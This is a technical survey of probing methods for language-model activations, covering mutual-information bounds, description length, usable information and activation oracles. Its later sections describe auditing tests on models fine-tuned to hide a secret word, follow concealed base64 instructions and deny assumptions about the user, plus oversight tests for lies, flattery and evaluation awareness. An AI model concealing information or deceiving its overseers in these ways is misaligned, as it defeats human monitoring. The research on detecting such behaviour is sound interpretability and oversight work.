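Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that probes should be weak. They took the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the representation is known. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly. However, a probe $q$ has an expected loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ that is never below it, so

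$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A probe with a lower loss brings the bound closer to the true value, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large it is. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property.

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks because these penalise memorisation, which they considered part of knowing a language. The best possible solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words, so selecting probes for selectivity means selecting those that are bad at memorising.

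But their argument creates a problem for probing. By the data processing inequality, $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$ for any encoder that gives every input sentence $S$ a distinct representation $R$, whether the encoder is good or useless. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that we would therefore learn about the language from a perfect probe, and nothing about the encoder.

What they measured instead was the gain over a simpler representation. A control function $\mathbf{c}$ reduces the representation to something like the identity of the word, and the gain is

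$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R)).$$

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" used the losses of two probes to estimate how much more information about part-of-speech tags BERT provides than fastText. BERT is a transformer that represents each word in context, while fastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText left 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested.

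In Basque the estimated gain was −0.06 bits, although the true gain cannot be negative. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) gives the error of the estimate $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}$ as

$$\mathcal{G} - \tilde{\mathcal{G}} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_{\phi}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, q_{\phi_c}),$$

where each KL term measures how far one probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. The errors cancel only if both probes fit equally well. In Basque, the probe on BERT apparently had more left to learn than the probe on fastText.

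Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers really want to know how easy information is to extract, and that counting the probe's layers doesn't measure this. They left it to others to define ease of extraction.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how easily labels can be predicted from activations by the number of bits needed to communicate the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send him all of them in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, she needs very few bits.

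In the online code, the two agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its random seed and its training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels at full cost. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the data run out. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total is

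$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's parameters after training on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose eight examples, each with one of two possible labels, are split into blocks of two, two and four. The labels in the first block take 2 bits with any encoder. With encoder A, the probe trained on the first two examples gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.8, or 0.32 bits per label. After training on four examples, it gives each correct label in the third block a probability of 0.95, or 0.07 bits per label. The total is $2 + 0.64 + 0.30 = 2.94$ bits. With encoder B, the probe learns more slowly. Its probability for each correct label is 0.5 in the second block, or 1 bit per label, and 0.8 in the third, for a total of $2 + 2 + 1.29 = 5.29$ bits. Both probes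 predict all four labels in the last block correctly, so their accuracy on that block is the same, but the code for B is almost twice as long.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the real tags took 173 kilobits to send and the random ones took 302. Accuracy on these vectors was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also separated trained from untrained encoders more clearly than accuracy did. On a second data set, tagging accuracy was 97.8% with ELMo's first recurrent layer and 95.7% with random recurrent layers, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

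They also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses more bits for weights that need more precision. The two codes mostly agreed. One exception was the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. For the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained encoder (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained encoder (55 kilobits against 65).

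### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues moved away from the advice to use the best probe regardless of size. They argued that choosing a probe by accuracy alone is just ordinary task engineering, while choosing by simplicity alone gives absurd results. The simplest probes do best on one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 to mark the word, so these vectors would seem to encode more grammar than BERT. This is partly due to the task, since a dictionary of each word's usual part-of-speech tag gets 86% of English tags right.

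Their solution was to train many probes of different complexity and keep those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. These form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarises the representation. One of their measures of complexity is a probe's accuracy on its training data after the labels of individual words have been shuffled. Scoring on training data makes sense because the aim is to measure how much the probe can memorise.

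Harder tasks separated the representations more clearly. When the probe had to find the head of every word in a sentence, English BERT scored an area of 0.57, fastText 0.40 and random word vectors 0.39. But in Marathi, fastText still scored slightly higher than BERT, at 0.27 against 0.25.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues also criticised description length because it depends on the prior, the assumptions about likely probes that Alice and Bob share in advance. A researcher could choose a prior that gives a favoured probe a short description. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but the agreed architecture, seed and training procedure play much the same role.

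### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave ease of extraction a formal definition. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $X$ is the lowest expected loss that any of them can reach,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big],$$

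where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label $y$. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

For example, let $X$ be two numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $Y$ be "yes" if they match and "no" otherwise. Without $X$, the uncertainty about $Y$ is 1 bit. The best linear probe on the two numbers still gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 in all four cases, so its uncertainty is also 1 bit and the usable information is 0. If the next layer multiplies the numbers, the product is $+1$ for "yes" and $-1$ for "no". A linear probe on the product can achieve a loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information rises to 1 bit.

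The mutual information was 1 bit at both layers. Usable information can grow because the encoder does computation that the probe would otherwise have to do. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no information in Shannon's sense but lets a reader with limited computing power use the message. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and processing can't increase it. A result therefore holds only for the stated family, and "the layer has 0.8 usable bits" means little unless the researcher names the kind of probe.

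Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues directly. They agreed that a representation cannot add mutual information, and concluded that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. They also improved on the usual comparison with a baseline, which subtracts the baseline's score from the representation's. Their method gives the baseline $B$ to both probes and the representation $\phi(X)$ to only one:

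$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X)).$$

Suppose a property has four equally likely values, so identifying its value takes 2 bits. The baseline reveals one bit and the representation reveals the other. Subtracting the baseline's information from the representation's gives $1 - 1 = 0$ bits, which wrongly implies that the representation adds nothing. Conditional probing instead subtracts the baseline's information from what the two reveal together, which gives the correct answer of $2 - 1 = 1$ bit.

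In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already in the word vectors fades this way, while the part that depends on context lasts much longer.

We can compare these measures by asking which ELMo layer better represents parts of speech. Hewitt and colleagues used a different corpus and a coarser set of tags, so only comparisons within each row are meaningful.

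| Measure | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Selectivity of the same probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Online code, shorter is better (Voita and Titov) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits |
| Usable information beyond the word vector (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits |

Selectivity is the only measure that favours the second layer. From the first layer to the second, accuracy on the real tags fell by 0.6 points and accuracy on the random tags by 6.0. Selectivity rose because words became harder to identify. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on one layer than for ranking layers. Conditional probing handles this problem better because both probes receive the word's identity. It reduces the first layer's lead from 0.04 to 0.02 bits.

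### How recent studies use these controls

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a larger probe and a control to find out why a simpler readout had failed. The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on six language models. Nadaf first looked for the answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers and has no trained parameters. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the logit lens ranked the correct answer in its top ten at most 10% of the time. Yet adding a suitable vector to the activations made the model give the correct answer far more often, in one case 88% of the time.

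The answers might have been present in a form that the logit lens cannot read. Nadaf therefore trained a two-layer probe on activations from ordinary prompts and tested it on held-out inputs. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical probe on shuffled pairs of inputs and labels. A combination counted as readable only if the real probe's top-ten accuracy exceeded the control's by at least 0.05.

The larger probe recovered five of the ten combinations:

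| Model and task | Logit lens | Two-layer probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 Instruct, first letter of a word | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1 Base, capital | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1 Base, broader category of a word | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, first letter of a word | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Instruct, capital | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.11 |

The Gemma result is convincing, but the Mistral one is marginal. The test used 18 of the 90 countries in the capitals task, so 0.118 is equivalent to about two countries.

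The control mattered most in the task of naming an object's colour, where Nadaf would otherwise have reported false positives on all six models. The real probe had the correct colour in its top ten 82–88% of the time, but the control probe reached 88–99%. There are few common colours, so a probe can score well by listing the most frequent ones regardless of the activation.

Three of the five combinations that the larger probe did not recover are also colour tasks. Nadaf describes all five as invisible to every decoder tried, and treats them as the strongest evidence that steering can work where nothing is readable. That claim is too strong for the colour tasks, because the control already scores at least 0.88 on them. Even a perfect probe could beat it by no more than 0.12, so the test had little chance of detecting the information. To settle the question, the test would have to use far fewer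 than ten top candidates.

Larger probes often give nearly the same results as linear ones. *Refit the Probe* repeated one of its analyses with a hidden layer added to the linear probe. The score rose from 0.961 to 0.969 on a transformer layer where the linear probe had done well, and fell from 0.560 to 0.525 where it had done poorly. The contrast between the two groups of models was therefore not a result of using a linear probe. This check is easy to run, and agreement between the two probes makes it less likely that a low score comes from the probe's form.

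*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) applied conditional probing to models that generate human movement. These models refine noise into motion step by step, and at each step they compute an estimate of the finished motion from their activations. Ghorbani set out to show that the activations contain information about physics that the estimate lacks. Linear probes seemed to confirm this. A fifth of the way through the refinement, they predicted the balance of the final motion with an $R^2$ of 0.838 from the best layer and 0.723 from the estimate.

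The gap disappeared once Ghorbani allowed nonlinear readouts and tuned them all the same way. On a larger pooled data set, the estimate reached 0.889 with or without a layer, and a layer alone reached 0.863. The layer had only held the information in a form that suited linear probes. The exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where one model's layers added about 0.08 to $R^2$.

Ghorbani also shows how such gains translate into usable information. For numerical predictions with Gaussian errors,

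$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y \mid B) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1 - R^2_{B}}{1 - R^2_{B,\phi}}.$$

If adding the layer raises $R^2$ from 0.50 to 0.75, the gain is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(0.50/0.25) = 0.5$ bits.

### When the probe is a pretrained language model

The papers that introduced these measures do not analyze the case where the probe is a verbalizer, which brings knowledge from its own pretraining. Most of what follows is therefore inferred from the measures' definitions.

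A control task with random labels doesn't detect the decoder's prior knowledge. Suppose a verbalizer reads people's names from activations and states their countries. It gets 90% right because it knows which names are common where. If each name is assigned a random country, that knowledge is useless and accuracy might drop to 20%. Selectivity would be 70 points, which looks excellent, even though the decoder supplied every correct country. Accuracy on random labels measures how much the decoder can memorise during fine-tuning, so subtracting it leaves the decoder's prior knowledge in the result. The experiment with invented biographies avoided this by shuffling the encoder's training facts, which made the decoder's assumptions about names wrong.

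Testing a verbalizer on an untrained encoder is conclusive only if the verbalizer still answers well. The encoder has learned nothing, so the answers must come from input text recovered from the activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. If the verbalizer fails, the reason may be that the untrained encoder's activations are harder to turn back into text. The verbalizer might still rely on recovering the text when given the trained encoder's activations.

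The online code length doesn't include the information in the probe's pretrained weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's starting point before Alice sends the first label, and here the starting point is a full language model. This is an extreme case of the objection about priors, because any label the model can guess takes few bits whether or not the encoder represents it. Adding the model's size to the code length would not help either. Eight billion parameters at 16 bits each come to 128 gigabits, while the part-of-speech labels took 173 kilobits, so any difference between encoders would be negligible in the total.

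Pareto probing has a similar gap. It measures a probe's complexity by how well the probe memorises shuffled labels. Two decoders could score the same on this measure even if one encodes far more information about the subject.

Conditional usable information does isolate what the activations add, provided that the baseline is the encoder's full input text. The researcher trains the same language model twice, once with the text alone and once with the text and the activations, and computes

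$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y \mid \text{text}) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \text{text}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \text{text}, \phi).$$

Anything the decoder has learned or can infer from the text lowers both terms, so their difference measures only the improvement that requires the activations. Under Shannon's definition of information, this difference would always be zero, because the activations are a function of the text. It can be positive here because the encoder may have learned facts that the decoder hasn't, or done computation that the decoder can't do.

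In the earlier example, the encoder was trained on articles in which Laura Whitcomb is Chilean. Given only the text, a decoder might assign "Chile" a probability of 0.05. If the activation raises this to 0.80, it adds $\log_2(0.80/0.05) = 4$ bits for that example. For Kenji Morita, who is Japanese in the encoder's training data, the decoder might assign "Japan" 0.90 with or without the activation, so the gain is 0 bits. The gain for a single example can also be negative, which, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, means the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

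The baseline must include the text. If the decoder saw only the question, it might assign "Japan" a probability of 0.05, and the activation would seem to add $\log_2(0.90/0.05) = 4.2$ bits even though it had supplied only Morita's name. A baseline with neither text nor activation is useful for a different purpose, measuring how much of a verbalizer's score comes from guessing.

If the text-only decoder is tuned less than the other, the activations will seem to add information, as the layers did in Ghorbani's first comparison. The decoder's strength also affects how to interpret a gain. The activations may help a weak decoder because the encoder has already done some reasoning that the decoder could not do from the text. If the decoder is at least as capable as the encoder, a gain more likely reflects something specific to the encoder, such as a fact found only in the encoder's training data.

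## Training a language model to answer questions about activations

A language model first turns each token of its prompt into a vector. Researchers can give it an activation to interpret by writing a prompt with a placeholder and inserting the activation into the model's computation at that position. The model then processes the activation as if it were part of the text. Methods that do this differ mainly in how much they train this model, called the decoder.

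### Patchscopes and SelfIE

With Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, a researcher can investigate, for example, what an encoder represents at the last token of a person's name. They save the activation there and write a second prompt that lists a few other names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. While the decoder processes this prompt, they replace its activation at the placeholder with the saved one. The decoder then continues the pattern by describing whoever the vector seems to represent. The decoder is usually the same model as the encoder, with no extra training. SelfIE, which Chen and colleagues published the same year, uses a prompt that has placeholders in place of a message and prompts the decoder to describe the message.

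Both methods require the decoder to be able to use an activation from one layer at another. Where it can't, Patchscopes allows an affine map, which replaces the activation $h$ with $Ah + b$. For activations of size 4,096, the map adds about 17 million parameters. It only translates between two vector spaces, so the decoder still hasn't been trained to answer questions about vectors in its prompt. Karvonen and colleagues found that decoders without this training scored near chance on seven yes/no classification tasks, though they suspect that the wording of the prompts partly caused this.

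### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, gave the decoder that practice by fine-tuning it on activations paired with questions and answers. Barez and colleagues explain that a commercial language model wrote both the questions and the prompts that the activations came from. A prompt might instruct the encoder to talk like a pirate and then add a message from a user. The decoder receives activations $h$ from that prompt and a question $q$, such as what tone the assistant will take. Training adjusts the decoder's parameters $\theta$ to make the correct answer $a$ more likely, one token at a time:

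$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, h).$$

A decoder that always received the activations over the pirate instruction could do well by recovering its words. Some training examples therefore contain only the activations over the user's message, or over the message and the reply. The encoder computed these activations after processing the instruction, so they contain some information about it, which the decoder has to learn to use.

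### How an activation oracle works

Earlier LatentQA decoders each handled a narrow range of questions. Karvonen and colleagues wanted one that could answer any question, and called it an activation oracle. To ask about three activations from layer 18, a researcher writes a prompt like this:

> Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The three separate question marks are placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation $h_i$ at placeholder $i$ becomes

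$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

where $v_i$ is the activation from the encoder and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a vector's length. If $h_i = (0,2)$ and $v_i = (30,40)$, the formula shrinks $v_i$ to $(1.2, 1.6)$, which has the same length as $h_i$, and the sum is $(1.2, 3.6)$. This matching lets the oracle accept vectors from any layer, and even differences between activations, without separate tuning. But it also discards information. The vector $(3,4)$ would have given exactly the same result, so the oracle cannot tell a strong activation from a weak one that points the same way.

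LatentQA replaces the placeholder's activation with the inserted one. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the placeholder activations grew during training. At the point of injection, they became 20 times as long when the injection came after the first layer and 100,000 times as long when it came after the second. Adding the inserted vector to the placeholder's activation, rather than replacing it, solved the problem. Injecting after the first layer was another option, but on Llama-3.3-70B it lowered performance by 1–11% on the three secret-keeping tests described below.

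The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training data | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Answer the LatentQA questions about how the encoder was told to behave |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Produce the text just before or just after the tokens that the activations came from |

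Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they want from ordinary text. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples in each set, a mixture with 60% context prediction beat one with none on most measures. But half of the context prediction examples ask for the preceding text, so about 30% of all the training examples teach the model to recover text from activations, which makes text inversion possible. For the classification data, Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit text inversion by giving only a single activation in two thirds of the examples. They also varied its position, because oracles that always read the same position generalised poorly.

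The oracle starts as a copy of the encoder. Training freezes the copied weights and fits a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Karvonen and colleagues used a rank of 64, at which the adapter adds 524,288 parameters to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, about 3% of the original count. Switching the adapter off restores the encoder, so one copy in memory can both produce the activations and answer questions about them. Training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B, 12 for Gemma-2-9B and 90 H200 GPU hours for Llama-3.3-70B. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 differed in several ways, including full fine-tuning instead of an adapter.

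Answering a question with an oracle takes more compute than running a simple probe. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, each answer requires several passes through the oracle, which takes more compute than producing the activation did.

### The auditing tests

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had designed to keep secrets. They collected activations while the model responded to a prompt meant to extract the secret, then asked the oracle one question. They wrote two versions of each question and used validation prompts to choose between them. They compared the oracles with white-box methods, which use the model's internals, and black-box methods, which only prompt it.

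In the secret-word test, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints for a word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best white-box method, which was based on the logit lens. These results used activations from the whole prompt. A decoder trained only on the LatentQA questions scored 4.4% with the whole prompt and 21.6% with a single activation from the start of the assistant's turn, so on this task choosing the right token helped about as much as the additional training data.

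In the hidden-constraint test, Llama-3.3-70B received an extra instruction in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model had learned to follow such instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best white-box method, after GPT-4.1 trimmed the oracle's conversational answers to the relevant phrase. A black-box method did better than both by starting a user message with words like "The secret is" and letting the model finish it.

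Each model in a third group had learned to assume that the user was a particular gender, male or female, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the assumed gender 97% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues used the model-difference test to see whether the oracle could help identify what fine-tuning had changed. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on risky financial advice, dangerous sports or bad medical advice, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and computed the difference between their activations over the first ten tokens. The oracle received these differences and described what was "happening in this text". A GPT-5 agent read ten such descriptions, could question both models, and guessed the topic of the fine-tuning.

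The oracle scored about 2 out of 5, the same as an existing method that needed tuning for each task and slightly above black-box questioning. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic. Higher scores required it to notice that the model was misaligned, but only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its topic, so 2 may have been close to the highest achievable score. These scores measure the agent's questioning as well as the oracle.

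Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the test with shuffled biographies of invented people, so that the facts could not be guessed from the names. For the three open models, untrained decoders were right about 5% of the time and the oracles about 14%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The encoders themselves answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions, so the facts may not have been firmly represented in their activations.

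### Why a secret outside the prompt is better evidence

An oracle can answer a question whose answer is in the encoder's prompt by recovering the text, without reading anything the encoder added. In the secret-word test, the prompt contains only a request for the word, so even recovering it perfectly would not help. The oracle's weights don't contain the secret either, because Karvonen and colleagues trained it on the original Gemma model and never on the secret-keeping copies.

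All 20 models received the same prompts, so an oracle that ignored the activations would answer the same way for all of them, and its average accuracy could not exceed 1 in 20, or 5%. The oracle's 21% is well above that baseline. For gender, the baseline is 50%, so 97% is also convincing. The hidden-constraint test is weaker evidence because the prompt contains the instruction in base64, which an oracle could in principle recover and decode.

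Even the secret-word result does not establish whether the encoder represented the word itself. Its activations might represent "yellow", "metal" and "expensive", and the oracle might infer "gold" from these. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a model represents several facts about a user but not that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality may infer it from those facts.

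When the oracle and encoder share weights, it is harder to tell whether an answer comes from the activations or from the oracle's own knowledge. This is not a problem in the secret-word and gender tests, because the secret exists only in the changes made by fine-tuning. But the oracle for an unmodified encoder starts with the same knowledge as the encoder. If it recovers the name Laura Whitcomb from the activations, it can supply any fact the encoder learned about her, even if the encoder did not retrieve that fact when it processed the sentence. The oracle may also be able to recover text from the activations and repeat the encoder's reasoning from it.

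*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour from a conversation transcript, without any inserted activations. On five tests, such as spotting lies and flattery, its mean AUROC was 0.907. Two larger models from other families trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647. The paper attributes the gap partly to the model's access to its own internal state. Whatever the explanation, an oracle may outperform an unrelated model because it shares weights with the encoder, not because of the activations it receives. The text-only baseline should therefore be a copy of the encoder with the same fine-tuning.

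Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) ran this text-only baseline once, early in their project for *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The baseline performed about as well as the oracle, but they were too unsure of the run to treat the result as strong evidence. If the result holds up, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some information, but they would be no better than a text-only copy for monitoring a model.

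### The June 2026 recipe

Bauer and colleagues tried to address two common complaints about oracles, that they invent details and that they give answers too vague to be wrong. They thought the LatentQA questions were partly responsible. Many of those questions ask for details of a complicated prompt that may not be retrievable from the activations, so training on them teaches the decoder to guess.

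The replacement used reasoning that the encoder had written while solving problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece in two and wrote a question about the second part. It was told to make the question hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. The other changes were to the layers, the text for context prediction and the injection strength.

To measure progress they built AObench, a set of 11 tests with scores adjusted for chance. In one, the oracle receives activations over identical tokens from different contexts, and its answers should differ. Others ask it to predict that the encoder is about to change its mind, or to find a secret word. Starting from the original recipe on Qwen3-8B, they measured these effects:

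| Change | Effect on the AObench score |
|---|---|
| New question data | 0.244 to 0.310 |
| Reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 | +0.025 |
| Reading five layers, 21 to 25 | +0.05 |
| Context prediction on the encoder's own reasoning instead of web text | 0.244 to 0.274 |
| Doubling the injected vector's length | Small gain |

All the changes together raised the score to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still call the gain in capability marginal, but the gain in usability substantial. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Invented details became more common at first, probably because a specific claim is easier to recognise as false. With the later changes, the score for avoiding them rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Language models judged many of the answers, and Bauer and colleagues warn that those judgments are noisy.

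Some poor results for oracles come from the way researchers score them. On questions about whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But its AUROC was 0.83 when Bauer and colleagues ranked the cases by how much probability it gave to "Yes" relative to "No". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a similar precaution by asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", with the options in both orders, and averaging the difference in the scores for the two words.

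The number of activations also matters. When asked why a model was about to change its mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 or more activations, it matched or beat Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. But more activations also make the text easier to recover, so the improvement could come from the recovered text or from other information in the activations.

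Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree is an easy way to reduce made-up answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per item and kept an item only if at least eight agreed. Only 19.4% of the items passed, but 94.3% of the kept answers were right, compared with 46.6% when they kept everything. Out of 100 items, this would leave about 18 correct answers and 1 wrong one, instead of 47 correct and 53 wrong, so the method discards most of the correct answers too.

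Agreement works as a filter here because the oracle's wrong answers vary. It would not catch an error that the oracle makes every time. In the Whitcomb example, a decoder that labels everyone American would output "the United States" all ten times, and that answer would pass the filter.

Bauer and colleagues also propose training oracles directly on activations from fine-tuned models, to make them better at finding what fine-tuning changed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on the activations of secret-word models and reports that fine-tuned oracles can start to miss particular concepts. If so, an oracle's failure to mention a concept is poor evidence that the activations lack it.

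### Reading every layer

In August 2026, Choi and colleagues published a recipe that inserts activations from every layer of the encoder into the corresponding layers of the oracle. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used this recipe for Qwen3.6-27B. The adapter has rank 16, and training takes 4,500 steps of 64 examples each, or 288,000 examples in total. Questions about what the encoder assumes about its user make up 37.5% of the data, and predicting web text from activations makes up another 37.5%. In the remaining 25%, the oracle predicts the encoder's replies or the next step of its written reasoning.

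Putting the encoder's activations into the matching layers of the oracle avoids the mismatch of feeding a middle-layer activation into an early layer. It also makes the oracle close to an encoder that reads the original text followed by the question. A transformer's later tokens get information about earlier ones from the activations at each layer, so if every layer at the placeholders holds the encoder's activations, the question's tokens have nearly the same information available as if they followed the original text. The text-only copy is therefore an especially important baseline for this design.

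On the five tests of oversight, the all-layer oracle had a mean AUROC of 0.796, about the same as Qwen3.6-27B judging its own transcripts without extra training (0.793) and below GLM-5.3, a more capable model that read the transcripts (0.828). The oracle outperformed GLM-5.3 and the fine-tuned copy that answers from transcripts on multiple-choice questions about how Qwen3.6-27B would reply to a prompt, such as which words or format it would use. It answered 71% correctly, compared with 63% for the fine-tuned copy and 48% for GLM-5.3. However, this test is close to the oracle's training, since a fifth of the training data consisted of predicting such replies.

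### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle's answer gives no indication of which part of the activation it depends on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by putting a bottleneck between the encoder and the decoder. (They call the bottleneck an "encoder" and the network under study the "subject model".) For each token's activation $a$, it computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b).$$

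Each of the 32,768 rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction of one concept. TopK keeps the 16 highest values and sets the others to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector $a'$ that the decoder can read. The decoder receives only $a'$ and a question. The bottleneck does not receive the question, so the concepts it selects have to be useful for many different questions.

Training begins with 48-token passages of ordinary web text. The encoder, Llama-3.1-8B, processes the first 32 tokens. The activations for the middle 16 pass through the bottleneck, and the decoder, a copy of Llama with an adapter, is trained to predict the last 16. Concepts tend to drop out of use during training, and nearly a third did so within 72 million tokens when nothing was done to prevent it. Huang and colleagues therefore added a loss term that pulls unused concepts towards activations they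 almost match, which kept more than 90% in use. They then froze the bottleneck and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its users.

Someone who doubts an answer can look up the active concepts, each of which has an automatically written description. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, the reason stated in its responses was usually concern for the user's safety. The decoder's output attributed the refusal to legal liability about half the time, and in 48 of the 50 cases the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts and responsibility.

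Huang and colleagues regard this as independent support for the decoder's answer, because a separate procedure wrote the descriptions. It does show that the answer had a basis in what the decoder received. But the description also covers full stops, formal contexts and references to future events, so the concept may well be active on many harmless prompts. A legal concept in the activations also does not show that Llama refused for legal reasons. There is causal support in a second case, where Llama wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates or times about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake.

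The bottleneck limits how much of the activation reaches the decoder, but not enough to prevent text inversion. There are about $2^{196}$ ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, so the choice can carry up to 196 bits per token, not counting the concepts' strengths. Identifying one token in Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes only 17 bits. Some of the learned concepts stand for individual words, such as the name "Luis". The bottleneck also doesn't limit the decoder's use of what it learned in training. If the encoder passes on only a concept for bombs and one for the law, the decoder can still suggest legal liability as a reason for refusing.

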